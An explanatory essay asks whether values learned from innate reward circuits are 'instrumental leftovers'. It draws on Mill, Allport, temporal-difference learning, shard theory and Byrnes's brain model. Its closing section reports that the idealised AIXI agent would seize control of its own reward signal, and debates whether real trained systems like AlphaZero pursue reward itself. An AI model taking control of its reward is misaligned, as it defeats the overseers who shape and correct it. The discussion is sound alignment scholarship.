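# Are all values learned from innate reward signals instrumental leftovers?

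## What the claim says and what "instrumental leftover" can mean

People want some things for what they lead to and others for their own sake. Something wanted for what it leads to can come to be wanted for its own sake, and the usual example is the miser. A man who grew up poor starts saving because money buys food, heat and a safe home. Forty years later he has more than he could spend and has lost interest in most of what it could buy, but he keeps saving because he now wants the money itself. His attachment to money is an instrumental leftover, meaning that he first valued money because it led to something else and now values it whether or not it still does.

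On one account of the mind, everybody values things like friendship and truth much as this miser values coins. On this account, babies are born with a small set of brain circuits that respond to things like sweetness, pain, touch and company, and people learn to care about everything else, from football to honesty, because it once led to a response in those circuits.

The idea is old in philosophy and psychology, and AI research has revived it. Engineers train many AI systems with rewards and want to know what lasting effects this training has. Some researchers also hope to build systems that learn what people value and act on it. They must decide whether such a system should serve a miser's love of coins or the comforts he first wanted the coins for.

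### Means, ends and reward

People want some things as means, for what they lead to, and others as ends, for their own sake. Many writers call the first kind "instrumental" and the second "terminal". Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) explains the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. The shopper pockets the car keys in order to open the car and drive to the supermarket, then takes them out again when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The shopper wanted the keys because of a belief about what they would lead to, and stopped wanting them when that belief changed. But people who enjoy eating chocolate do not derive that preference from what they believe will follow from eating it, as Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* points out.

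Yudkowsky also gives a small formal version, for an idealised decision-maker. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome O, and a probability P(O | A) links each action A to each outcome. The expected utility of an action adds up the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The decision-maker takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a man's sister has a deadly infection. Her survival counts 1 and her death 0, and she would survive with probability 0.9 if he gave her penicillin and 0.3 if he did not. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. Penicillin itself does not appear in U. Its value comes entirely from making her survival more likely, so if the man came to believe that penicillin causes the infection, it would lose that value without changing the value of his sister's life.

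In these terms, a leftover is something that first mattered only through the probabilities, as a means to something else, and is now valued in the utility function itself. An ideal decision-maker never makes this change, and people usually don't either. Yudkowsky points out that nobody opens car doors all day for the sake of opening them. Misers are an exception, perhaps partly because the human mind doesn't firmly separate instrumental values from terminal ones and, as Yudkowsky suspects, doesn't store the whole history of how each value arose.

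The same thing can be both a means and an end. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people acquire their ends, gives the example of a runner who enjoys running and also runs to stay healthy.

Reward is different from either. A learning process, in a brain or a computer, needs some measure of how good the present moment is. A reward signal is the number or brain event that provides this measure, and the learning process strengthens thoughts and actions that came before a high reward. Innate reward circuitry is the set of brain systems, fixed largely by the genes, that produce these signals without having to learn when to do so.

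An article in the magazine Asterisk describes one detailed account of that circuitry, by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and produces little of use at birth, and a steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly hard-wired and supplies the signals from which the rest of the brain learns. These signals track food and warmth, and also play, exploration and social bonding, rather than survival or reproduction as such. A signal that tracked survival or reproduction directly would come too late to learn from, because the animal would already have died or failed to mate.

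How long this innate list is makes a large difference to the argument, because every item on it is one fewer for learning to account for. Rigoli finds general agreement on food, water, sex and pain. Beyond these Rigoli sees evidence for a social group of innate motives, since very young children in every culture studied seek bonding and joint attention, and for a cognitive group that includes curiosity and the pull of novelty. (Rigoli's "reward function" covers everything that a person treats as worth having in itself, learned or innate, so it is a wider thing than the innate signal.)

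### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. People learn all their values by reinforcement from innate reward circuits.
2. People came to value what they learned in this way because it led to reward.
3. Whatever a person came to value for that reason has been a means to reward.
4. People now value these things for their own sake.

It follows that every human value is an instrumental leftover, a former means that has become an end.

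Premise 1 is a claim about brains. The essay *Shard Theory*, which outlines a research programme on how reinforcement produces values, illustrates it with a baby and a lollipop. The baby's first movements are close to random. Eventually one of them brings a lollipop to the tongue, and the sugar activates hard-wired circuitry. A crude process of credit assignment then strengthens the computations that were just running, including one that responds to a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field. This makes the baby a little more likely to reach the same way when it next sees a red disc. Over years, with richer surroundings and more capable computations, this process is supposed to produce a grown person's values. The essay says the programme will probably not succeed.

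Premise 2 adds little to premise 1 beyond the word "because", but premise 3 depends heavily on that word. "Because it led to reward" gives the cause of a change in the baby's brain. "A means to reward" sounds like a description of what the baby wanted, but the baby wanted the lollipop. A reader can therefore accept the first two premises without accepting premise 3.

Premise 4 looks like common observation, though a cynic will deny it. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother cares only about her own state of mind and helps her son because believing him well makes her happy. When told that some mothers die for their sons, the philosopher answers that such a mother must have valued the feeling of importance attached to her decision. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the state of mind that produces a choice with the outcome the choice is meant to bring about. A mother has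 to imagine her son alive in order to act, but her goal is for him to be alive, and imagining it is only a means to that goal. This separates the leftover claim from egoism, with which people easily confuse it. If the cynic were right, there would be no leftovers, because people would still value such things only as means. The leftover claim is about how the mother came to love her son for his own sake, so it presupposes that she does.

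### Mill and Allport

The psychological half of the argument goes back at least to a 1731 essay in which John Gay held that people develop benevolent motives by associating the happiness of others with their own (Lustila 2018, *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*). Mill gave the best-known statement in *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he defended the doctrine that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end and had to account for the fact that they also desire virtue and money.

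Mill's answer was association. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and that desire can keep growing as the desires money could serve fade. Power and fame are similar, except that each seems to bring some immediate pleasure of its own. Mill thought people want them so intensely because they help with nearly everything else a person might want. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner later made a related conjecture about money and other things that accompany many kinds of reward, but Rigoli reports that experiments have given it modest support at best. Virtue, for Mill, starts in the same way as money. At first, people's only motive for it is that it brings pleasure and prevents pain, but some come to love it for itself. He thought life would be poor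 without such acquired pleasures, which can outlast the primitive ones and even be more intense.

Mill held that money had become "part of the end", one of the ingredients of the miser's happiness, rather than a second end besides happiness. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), thought this was nonsense. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither, so calling them part of happiness erases the distinction between means and ends that Mill's own doctrine depends on. Moore seems right about the coins. A defender could answer that the ingredient is the pleasure of owning them, but then owning them is a means to that pleasure, and the miser does not want money for itself. The leftover argument needs only Mill's observation about misers, which this dispute over his hedonism doesn't affect.

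The psychologist Gordon Allport accepted the observation but not the hedonism. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against colleagues who traced every adult motive to a few instincts and believed that those instincts still powered it. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then run independently of them, which he called "functional autonomy". For example, a sailor may have learned to love the sea while struggling to earn a living. He is now a rich banker and no longer has that original motive, but he hungers for the sea as much as ever. Similarly, a musician first stung into practising by a slur now loves the instrument more than anything else. Allport called any remaining bond between the old motive and the new "historical, not functional", like the bond between a tree and its seed.

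These examples are illustrations, and Allport assumed the histories rather than documenting them. He also had to answer a good objection from William McDougall. An earlier psychologist, Robert Woodworth, had written that the mechanisms by which people satisfy their drives can become drives themselves. McDougall asked why a skill does not then become a stronger drive as a person perfects it. Adults have practised walking and dressing for decades, but hardly anyone gets dressed for its own sake. Allport conceded that Woodworth's wording failed, and proposed that only unfinished skills and pursuits have driving power. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, an adult does not, and a scholar keeps going because learning is never finished. This explains the scholar well, and perhaps the miser, whose pile is never complete, but it fits the sailor who became a banker less well, because he is not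 trying to finish anything at sea.

### Three tests

Allport's remark about the historical bond raises two questions that are easy to confuse when both are described with the word "leftover", and Mill's miser raises a third. It helps to have a separate test for each.

- **Origin.** The person first valued the thing for what it led to.
- **Present role.** The person does not now want the thing as a means.
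- **Persistence.** The want would survive the person's learning that the thing no longer leads where it used to.

A leftover, as defined at the start, has to meet the criteria for origin and persistence, but not the one for present role. Suppose Rigoli's runner took up running for her health and has come to love it, so that she would carry on even if her doctor told her it did her heart no good. Her love of running is a leftover, even though she still runs partly for her health. Cases like hers are probably more common than those in which the original purpose has gone completely.

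The tests can also give different results in the other direction. A man takes an umbrella to work every morning without thinking about rain, and he may need a moment to say what the umbrella is for. But when he moves to a desert and learns that it doesn't rain there, he leaves it at home. Having no purpose in mind is therefore weak evidence that someone wants a thing for itself, and people's reports about their own ends should be treated with caution for the same reason. Yudkowsky suggests asking oneself, "Would you still do this if that were so?", but warns that even this is error-prone. This question is the persistence test carried out in imagination. Psychologists run the test on animals by spoiling an outcome and watching whether the animal still works for what used to lead to it.

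Persistence needs one refinement, because the link between a means and its end can fail in two ways. The person can stop wanting the end, or the means can stop providing it. Mill describes the first case, in which money still buys things but the miser no longer wants them. In the second, the miser still craves comfort, but the government withdraws the banknotes. A miser who kept hoarding after he lost his appetites, but burned the notes once they were worthless, would have shown that he had come to love the power to buy. One who kept counting the worthless notes would love something closer to the paper. Both men have leftovers, but different ones, and testing only one kind of failure could not tell them apart.

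### What a value can be left over from

The young saver wanted money because he saw that it would get him the food and safety he wanted. His later love of money is left over from ends he held himself. A signal in the brain strengthened the baby's reach for the lollipop, but the baby had no such plan and neither knew about the signal nor aimed at it.

In AI research, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a good deal of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would choose the reward signal without pizza over pizza without the reward signal. Someone who would take the pizza is not a reward optimizer, even if their liking for pizza comes entirely from reward signals. Those signals led them to want pizza without ever being the thing they wanted.

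The argument's conclusion therefore has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, every human value was once a means to some end that its owner held. In the weak form, every human value exists because it used to lead to a reward signal, whether or not anyone cared about the signal. The weak form allows that a person wanted the thing for its own sake from the start, so "leftover" is a slightly odd name for it. Premises 1 and 2 support the weak form. The strong form also requires premise 3, read as a claim about what people were pursuing. Four cases show how much the choice between the two forms matters.

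| | Origin: began as a means? | Present role: no longer a means? | Persistence: outlives the old link? | Left over from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miser's money | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only his appetites fade | Ends he held |
| Checking the phone | Yes | Yes, much of the time | Often | An end held, then a reward signal |
| Love of a friend | Sometimes | Largely | Yes | Usually a reward signal alone |
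| A taste for sugar | No | Yes | No link to break | Neither |

The miser fits every test, but his desire for money may not be left over from reward. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which calls the change from means to end "intrinsification" and also uses money as its example, cites experimental evidence that receiving money can activate the reward system in adult brains as pleasant tastes and smells do. If so, the miser's desire for money is left over from his desire for the comforts it once led to, but it is not, so far, left over from reward, because money still leads to reward.

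A woman first checks her phone because she wants to hear from people. A year later she reaches for it in the cinema, even though it is switched off and no message can arrive. It is doubtful that she values checking, though her case looks even cleaner than the miser's. Mill wrote that will begins as the child of desire but can pass under the rule of habit, so that people do from habit what they no longer desire, at times against their own deliberate preference. McDougall's perfected skills belong in the same category. The woman has a leftover action, but she has a leftover value only if she wants to check rather than merely doing it. Unlike the miser, who would not be glad to lose his money, she might be glad to lose the habit.

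Love for another person can be a leftover in the strong or the weak sense, depending on how it began. Allport describes a young mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in old age. Through caring for the child she comes to love him, and she stands by him when he turns out a disgrace. Her love is a leftover in the strong sense because the care began as a means to ends she already had. Most friendships start differently. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises a proposal by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner: when a person sees a friend smile, the reward circuitry responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time together or to tell a joke, gain influence over later decisions. The person telling the joke wanted to make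 the friend laugh, and need not have wanted reward and picked the friend as a way to get it. Love that grows from such episodes is therefore a leftover only in the weak sense.

A taste for sugar is not a leftover of either kind, because sweetness triggers the innate circuitry directly. The liking never depended on a belief about what sweetness leads to, so we can't test whether it would survive the loss of that belief. Premise 1 therefore has to exclude values that the circuits supply directly. Being left over from reward also differs from being left over from evolutionary fitness. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek have the evolutionary sense in mind in *Terminal Value*, where they describe health, friendship and curiosity as values that once served the spread of genes and have become human ends.

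### Whether "terminal" only marks what came first

All of this assumes a real difference between ends and means. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that the difference may amount to little more than which came first. He compares values to genes. Suppose a biologist called a plant's chlorophyll genes "terminal" and its other genes "instrumental", there to help pass the chlorophyll genes on. This scheme would predict quite well, since other genes do evolve in ways that spread the chlorophyll genes, but it would be wrong. The chlorophyll genes simply came early, later genes had to be compatible with them, and replacing them now would break too much. Ngo thinks that human values grow in the same way. Early values give rise to strategies, which become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. On this view, a full description would record which goals have power over which others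 and how easily each could be replaced, and it would not need a separate property of being terminal.

If Ngo is right, the leftover argument still correctly describes how values such as honesty arise, but it does much less to discredit them. On his picture, warmth and sweetness came before honesty but are no more real as values, although calling honesty a leftover suggests that they are. He also welcomes the process, because the later goals can satisfy the earlier ones and go far beyond them, much as Mill thought that life would be poor without acquired pleasures.

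The distinction survives in one respect, because only some wants depend on evidence. A man who eats spinach only because he thinks it healthy will stop when he learns otherwise, while a man who likes spinach will not. The persistence test detects this difference regardless of which want came first. Even when a strategy does harden into a value, the change may be unwelcome. A charity that hires staff to serve its founders' purpose can end up serving the staff, and the founders might have tried hard to prevent that. Strategies also do not always harden. Some people love the sea after one afternoon on it, while plenty of others work for thirty years at a job that feeds their families and never come to care about the job.

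## How a reward signal produces a learned value

Whether a strategy becomes a value depends partly on how learning works. Machine learning researchers have written learning rules simple enough to work through by hand, and neuroscientists have adopted one of them, the temporal-difference rule, as a model of learning in the brain. A learner that follows this rule keeps a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and adjusts the estimates as it goes along.

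### The temporal-difference rule

Each time the learner passes from one situation to the next, it revises its estimate for the situation it has just left:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

- s is the situation the learner has just left, and s' is the one it has entered.
- V(s) and V(s') are its current estimates of the reward still to come from each.
- r is the reward that arrived between the two.
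- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later reward count for less.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what the learner expected at s and what it has since received and now expects. If things have gone better than expected, the error is positive and V(s) rises, and if worse, V(s) falls.

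The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a commuter who predicts how long the drive home will take. As she leaves the highway, she expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a slow truck and expects to need another 10. Her estimate at the highway exit now looks 5 minutes too low, so with α at 0.5 and no discounting she raises it to 17.5. The rule corrects an earlier guess using a later one, so she can make this change before she gets home and finds that the drive from the exit took 23 minutes.

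The commuter predicts minutes without wanting them. The rule is a method of prediction, and its estimates affect what a learner pursues only if the learner uses them to choose. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard theory of how brains use such estimates to choose. Neurons that release dopamine signal the error, and the brain uses this signal both to correct the estimate and to evaluate the action the animal has just taken, so that the animal repeats actions that turned out better than expected. Reaching a situation with a high V can therefore strengthen an action in the same way that food does.

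### Ten units of juice

Suppose a learner sees a light (cue A), then hears a tone (cue B), then gets juice worth 10. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. Both cues start with a value of 0, and the learner updates A's value before B's on each trial.

On the first trial A doesn't change, because B is still worth nothing when the learner reaches it. The juice then moves B halfway from 0 to 10, to 5. On the second trial A leads to B, whose value of 5 counts as 4.5 after discounting, so A moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, to 2.25. The values continue to rise until B settles at 10 and A at 9. The table shows these changes and what happens if the experimenter then removes the juice.

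| Trial | A, with juice | B, with juice | A, juice removed | B, juice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| In the long run | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

No juice ever arrives during the light, so all of A's value has come from B. Something similar happens in animals. Researchers in Pavlov's laboratory took a dog that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome and paired the metronome with a black square. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square, though food had never followed it.

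When the juice stops, B falls at once, but A doesn't start to fall until the second trial, because on the first the light still leads to a tone worth 10. After n trials without juice, B is 10/2ⁿ and A is 9(n + 1)/2ⁿ. After three trials the learner values the light more than three times as highly as the tone, although the light was only useful for leading to the tone. This difference is only a delay, since both values are below 0.1 after ten trials, but a learner observed after three could be mistaken for a small version of the miser, who loves the means and has lost interest in the end.

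Now suppose the experimenter spoils the juice, which still follows the tone. In another room, with no light or tone, the learner drinks the spoiled juice until juice is worth nothing to it. A stays at 9 and B at 10 because the rule changes V(s) only when the learner passes through s. When the cues return, B begins to fall on the first trial, while A keeps its full value for that trial.

A planner would drop both values at once. It stores beliefs about what leads to what and what each outcome is worth in itself, then calculates the value of each action when it has to choose. In Rigoli's example, someone in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The chocolate is worth 10 and the fridge itself 0, so opening the fridge is worth 9. If the person learns that the chocolate has gone mouldy, only the chocolate's stored worth has to change, and opening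 the fridge becomes worthless even though the person has not opened it again.

Choosing actions from stored values takes little computation. A planner that looks ten steps ahead, with three choices at each step, has to compare 59,049 paths, while a learner with stored values only has to look up three numbers. However, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that such a learner can't adjust to a change in the world until it has directly experienced where its behaviour now leads.

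Rats fall somewhere in between. Dayan describes an experiment, structured like the juice example, in which hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to get a food pellet. The experimenters then fed half the rats until they were full and tested all of them without giving any pellets. The full rats performed the second action, which came just before the food, much less than the hungry rats, but they performed the first action just as often. Other rats had eaten a few pellets while full before the test, with no chance to perform either action, and they cut back on the first action as well. A pure table of stored values cannot explain this last result, because those rats had not repeated the sequence while full before the test, and a pure planner with an accurate estimate of how little a full rat wants food would have dropped both actions from the start.

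Dayan's explanation is that animals evaluate cues by two routes. In the hard-wired route, the cue calls up the food it predicts, and the animal values that food according to its present needs. The learned route stores estimates of value, much as the temporal-difference rule does. The hard-wired route has more influence when the food is close in time, so when the animal's needs change, the value of whatever comes just before the food changes immediately.

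In another experiment that Dayan describes, the hard-wired route seems to raise a value rather than lower it. Rats drank salty water with one added flavour and sugary water with another. The experimenters then made them badly short of salt for the first time in their lives, and the rats immediately preferred the flavour that had been paired with salt, even in plain water. Dayan grants that the experiments don't settle the details of the model, but they show that the simple rule doesn't fully account for animals' behaviour.

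### Direct and derived value

In the juice example, the juice arrives at B, so B is directly rewarded, with an r of 10. At A, r is 0 and V is 9, so A has only derived value, which it gets from what follows.

Whether a situation's value is direct or derived depends on how finely one divides up the situations. The innate circuits respond to the juice, not the tone. If the taste of the juice counts as a separate situation, then the taste is directly rewarded and its value settles at 10. The tone, like the light, then has only derived value, with the tone at 9 and the light at 8.1. A situation can also have both kinds of value. For example, dinner with friends tastes good and may lead to other good evenings.

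The stored number does not show which kind of value it represents. If the original example had a third cue, C, which came with a sip of lemonade worth 9 and led to nothing else, V(C) would settle at 9, the same as V(A). If the juice then went bad, A should lose its value and C should keep it, but a learner with only these two numbers couldn't tell which one to lower. A planner could, because it stores what each outcome is worth in itself separately from its beliefs about what leads to what.

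The reward r is a signal from the reward circuitry, and a person may never have wanted the thing that triggers it, so we can't equate direct reward with ends and derived value with means. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, says he knows it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. For him cocaine would have a high r, but its V is close to 0 because he has only read about the drug and never had the experience that would raise its V.

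The temporal-difference rule can leave V(s) higher than the reward that would in fact follow, as it is for both cues after the juice has gone bad. But the rule never turns A's derived value into direct reward. However often the light has led to juice, r at A is still 0, and if the learner keeps meeting the cues without juice, V(A) will return to 0 as well. The rule alone therefore produces values that lag behind the facts, but not permanent leftovers. A leftover can last only if something prevents the correction or if people acquire values in some other way.

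### Credit assignment and shard theory

The juice example assumes that the learner already divides the world into a light, a tone and some juice, which a baby does not. When reward arrives, a lot has just happened in the baby's brain, and credit assignment has to determine which parts of that activity to strengthen.

*Shard Theory* suggests one crude method that simple innate circuits might use: strengthen whatever computations were running in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. This strengthens random twitches along with useful movements, but twitches don't reliably lead to reward, so later experience doesn't keep strengthening them. Useful computations can also become linked. If a baby's screams happen to bring a lollipop within reach and the baby reaches for it, the reward strengthens both the screaming and the reaching.

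Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who set out the theory in 2022, assume that the detailed wiring of the cortex is close to random at birth, that the brain constantly trains itself to predict what will happen next, and that innate circuits strengthen the thinking that led to reward. Their example is an infant with a circuit that responds to sugar when she is hungry. At first she learns little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch of juice when it appears in the middle of her view. Later she has a rough picture of the room, including things she can't see. One day there is juice behind her, and she happens to turn round, sees it, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the reaching, so she becomes more likely to turn when she believes there is juice behind her. In time she learns to make plans. Pope and Turner argue that the influences built up by earlier juice rewards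 favour plans that she expects to end in juice, rather than in reward as such.

Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for a collection of influences on decisions built up by similar rewards. They define a value as any influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others, and they accept that a liking for doughnuts counts as one. A shard is strongest in situations like those in which the rewards came. They use this to explain why most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In their account, the rewards that taught people to care for children came mostly when they were face to face with a child.

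An explanation like this is easy to produce once the behaviour is known, so it matters whether the theory rules anything out. Pope and Turner invent the claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. They can think of no history of reward that would produce this effect, so the theory predicts that it doesn't exist. Almost anyone would predict that without the theory, but the example shows that an explanation must include a plausible history of reward in similar situations.

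Unlike a stored estimate, a shard doesn't become mistaken when the reward that produced it disappears. V(A) estimates how much reward will follow the light, so 9 becomes the wrong number when the juice stops coming. The infant's tendency to favour plans with juice in them doesn't estimate anything, so it wouldn't become wrong if manufacturers took the sugar out of juice. It might still fade, depending on how the brain's learning rule treats a reward that fails to arrive. Pope and Turner deliberately leave that rule open, so their account explains how the infant comes to want juice but doesn't predict how long she would keep wanting it once it stopped tasting sweet.

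### Two subsystems and a phone

Byrnes explains in more detail how innate circuits can shape wants for things the genes could not have anticipated. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to the learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum.

The hard-wired steering subsystem has to respond to thoughts about cakes, taxes and weddings, but it has no concept of any of them. Byrnes proposes that a large set of learned predictors translates each thought into terms the innate circuits can use, such as how likely a sweet taste or a pain in the arm is. Suppose someone bites into an unfamiliar kind of cake. The sugar on the tongue triggers the innate circuits, and the predictors connect the thought active at that moment, roughly "I am eating this cake", with sweetness. A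 week later the person thinks of buying the same cake. The predictors forecast something sweet, and the steering subsystem rates the thought as good. Thoughts rated good persist and lead to action, and other thoughts quickly replace those rated bad.

On this view, credit assignment roughly works by crediting whatever thought is active. This leads to mistakes, as in a story Byrnes retells from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt a fluttering in her stomach on a date and took it for love, then found out that evening that she was coming down with flu. There are also built-in limits on what can get credit for what. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't easily learn the reverse pairings.

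Byrnes thinks the brain has no built-in distinction between instrumental and final preferences. If a thought gets a good rating, the computation looks the same whether the thing is good for what it leads to or good in itself. He gives the example of his first smartphone, which he initially took out of his pocket only to check Twitter. The thought of doing both got a good rating because of the Twitter part. After a while, credit assignment attached a good rating to reaching into his pocket, and he began to take the phone out without knowing why.

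Even if the brain doesn't separate means from ends, Yudkowsky's shopper can still put the car keys down as soon as the radio reports that there is no chocolate. Byrnes would say that the shopper never had a preference for picking up keys, only a thought about picking up the keys and getting chocolate, which lost its appeal when there was no chocolate to get. People can therefore do something as a means in two ways. They can do it as part of a plan they have in mind, in which case news can change their choice as it would a planner's. Or they can do it because the act itself has acquired a good rating, which, like V(A), doesn't change when the news arrives. Byrnes calls the second an "instrumental preference", which is slightly confusing because the person may no longer have any purpose in mind.

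Byrnes's claim that the brain keeps no label rests mainly on his model of the brain and on introspection. He also mentions a survey by Spencer Greenberg, in which some people said they cared that beautiful things exist even if nobody would ever see them. Byrnes expects that some readers who ask themselves whether they agree will have to stop and think, as though they had no stored answer. This is only weak evidence, because people also hesitate over things they do know. The rats that lost interest in the action next to the food suggest that brains keep at least some record of what a cue is good for. It seems safer to say that a good rating can become separated from the reason for it than that the brain never keeps the reason.

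Byrnes can vaguely imagine an artificial system that does label its learned values, by attaching a note to each highly rated concept that records how the concept got its rating. The note on "reach into pocket" would point to "Twitter", and the note on "Twitter" would point to some innate drive. He is unsure whether this would work.

### Why learning may never correct a stored value

With enough visits and a learning rate above zero, the temporal-difference rule would eventually remove an out-of-date value, but several things can prevent this in practice.

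The simplest is that learning stops. If α is 0, no error has any effect, however large. Engineers often switch learning off when they finish training an AI system and put it to use, though brains don't stop learning this way. Stopping also preserves mistakes that further learning would have corrected. If the learner in the juice example had stopped after three trials, it would have permanently valued the light at 4.5, half of what the light was worth.

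A cue may also gain no value because another cue already predicts the reward. When several cues are present together, many learning models add up their values to predict the reward. Suppose a bell already predicts the juice perfectly, with a value of 10, and the experimenter starts flashing a lamp whenever the bell rings. The two cues together predict 10 and the juice is worth 10, so the error is 0 and the lamp gains no value, even though it predicts the juice as well as the bell does. Psychologists call this blocking and find it in animals. It happens when the two cues start together. If the lamp starts flashing before the bell rings, the lamp does gain value, and the bell gradually loses some of its own.

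Byrnes thinks that something like blocking also affects which concepts people come to care about. A girl might get her father's full attention only when they play chess. The thought of chess soon predicts the attention, so she comes to love chess. When she is older, she could form the more accurate idea that her father made those evenings good. But as long as chess and his attention go together, no prediction error moves any of the value from chess to him. Only evenings that separate them, such as chess with a bored stranger or a long walk with her father, could do that. Without such evenings, what she ends up loving will depend on which idea she formed first.

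Errors can also go unnoticed because the innate circuits have little to check a thought against. Byrnes suggests that when a thirsty man feels water on his tongue, the steering subsystem has independent evidence that something good is happening, and it can override a predictor that indicates otherwise. When the same man works on a mathematical problem in his head, the subsystem has almost no information of its own about whether his latest idea is any good. It mostly uses the predictor's rating, which then serves to train the ratings of earlier thoughts. Value can therefore pass from one idea to the next through a long train of thought, with little to correct it if it is wrong.

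Finally, a learned value may stay wrong because the learner never tries the thing again. A boy who is carsick an hour after eating mushrooms may hate mushrooms from then on, and so never eat the harmless ones that would change his mind. Values that are too low persist in this way. When a value is too high, the learner usually goes back, is disappointed, and revises it, unless circumstances keep him away. Allport's banker, who still longs for the sea he sailed as a young man, may never find out how he would feel now about a wet bunk and a night watch. His longing might survive another voyage, in which case he does love the sea, or it might only be an estimate that he has had no occasion to revise.

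People sometimes deliberately avoid experiences that would trigger reward. *Shard Theory* points out that most people don't take heroin, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuitry. They can foresee that taking it would strengthen a desire for the drug, and that they would then do little for their children, their work or anything else they now care about.

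## Whether reward is something that values were ever a means to

Most people refuse heroin, which is a problem for premise 3, the claim that whatever a person came to value because it led to reward has been a means to reward. If people wanted reward itself, those who know that heroin is an excellent way to get it would feel drawn to the drug.

Something is a means only if somebody wants what it leads to. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) reports that the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think an instrumental desire comes from a desire for something else and a belief about how to get it. So singing can be a means to reward only for somebody who wants reward and believes singing will bring it.

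Suppose a small boy sings at home, his mother's delight triggers his reward circuitry, and twenty years later singing is one of the things he cares about most. Premises 1 and 2 are true of him. Whether premise 3 is true depends on how reward relates to what people want, and there are at least four views about that. He may have wanted the reward. The reward may have changed him without his wanting the reward itself. It may have been evidence from which he discovered that he valued singing. Or singing may have become a reward for him, in a sense of "reward" where something's being a reward for you is all it takes for you to want it.

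### Reward as an end

On the simplest view, the boy wanted reward and sang to get it. Hedonism is the version of this view in which people want pleasure. The essay *Contra hard moral anti-realism* describes values as rules of thumb that people came to care about because following them reliably improved how experience felt. It offers a bet of $2,000 against $1 that a reader being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes. The bet would almost certainly be won, but that would show only that people care about how their experience feels, which hardly anyone denies, and not that they care about nothing else.

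A theory that Carruthers (2023) discusses in *On Valence* would give premise 3 better support. Valence is the good or bad side of a feeling. The theory treats good valence as the instruction "more of this!" and bad valence as "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself. If valence also underlies every decision, people make all their decisions in order to have certain experiences. They would not need a concept of reward to do so, because a wordless "this" can pick out a feeling. That matters because snails also learn from good and bad outcomes, and few people think snails have concepts of their own mental states. Even a baby with a lollipop could then be pursuing the sweet feeling, and the lollipop would have been a means to it from the start.

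Carruthers rejects the theory of instructions and argues that valence represents how good or bad things are for the animal. He reasons that valence reliably carries this information, which explains why it came to guide learning and decisions. This argument alone shows only that the theory is incomplete, since, as Carruthers allows, a feeling might both inform and instruct. But if a hiker's fear of a bear were only an instruction to have less fear, taking a fast enough tranquilliser would serve her as well as escaping, and most hikers would rather escape.

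The case is stronger for artificial agents, because engineers can design one to pursue reward. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner that no real computer could run, always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its own reward if it could, but he doubts that any real system trained by reinforcement is becoming like AIXI.

The writer Gwern argues that real systems that plan also pursue reward. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position is. Its reward depends only on whether it wins, not on the margin. Such programs have a reputation for giving up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer. A program that had only learned to value captures, because captures used to come before wins,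 would not do this. In Gwern's view, the network only saves time. The longer the program searches, the more of its estimates it can replace with actual results, and the less the network's errors matter.

Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength does not come from searching for reward directly, and that the trained system may favour something that used to go with reward, such as winning. Ordinary games can't show whether it favours reward or winning, because the two always occur together in them. Applying Turner's pizza test would require offering the program a choice between a win without reward and reward without a win.

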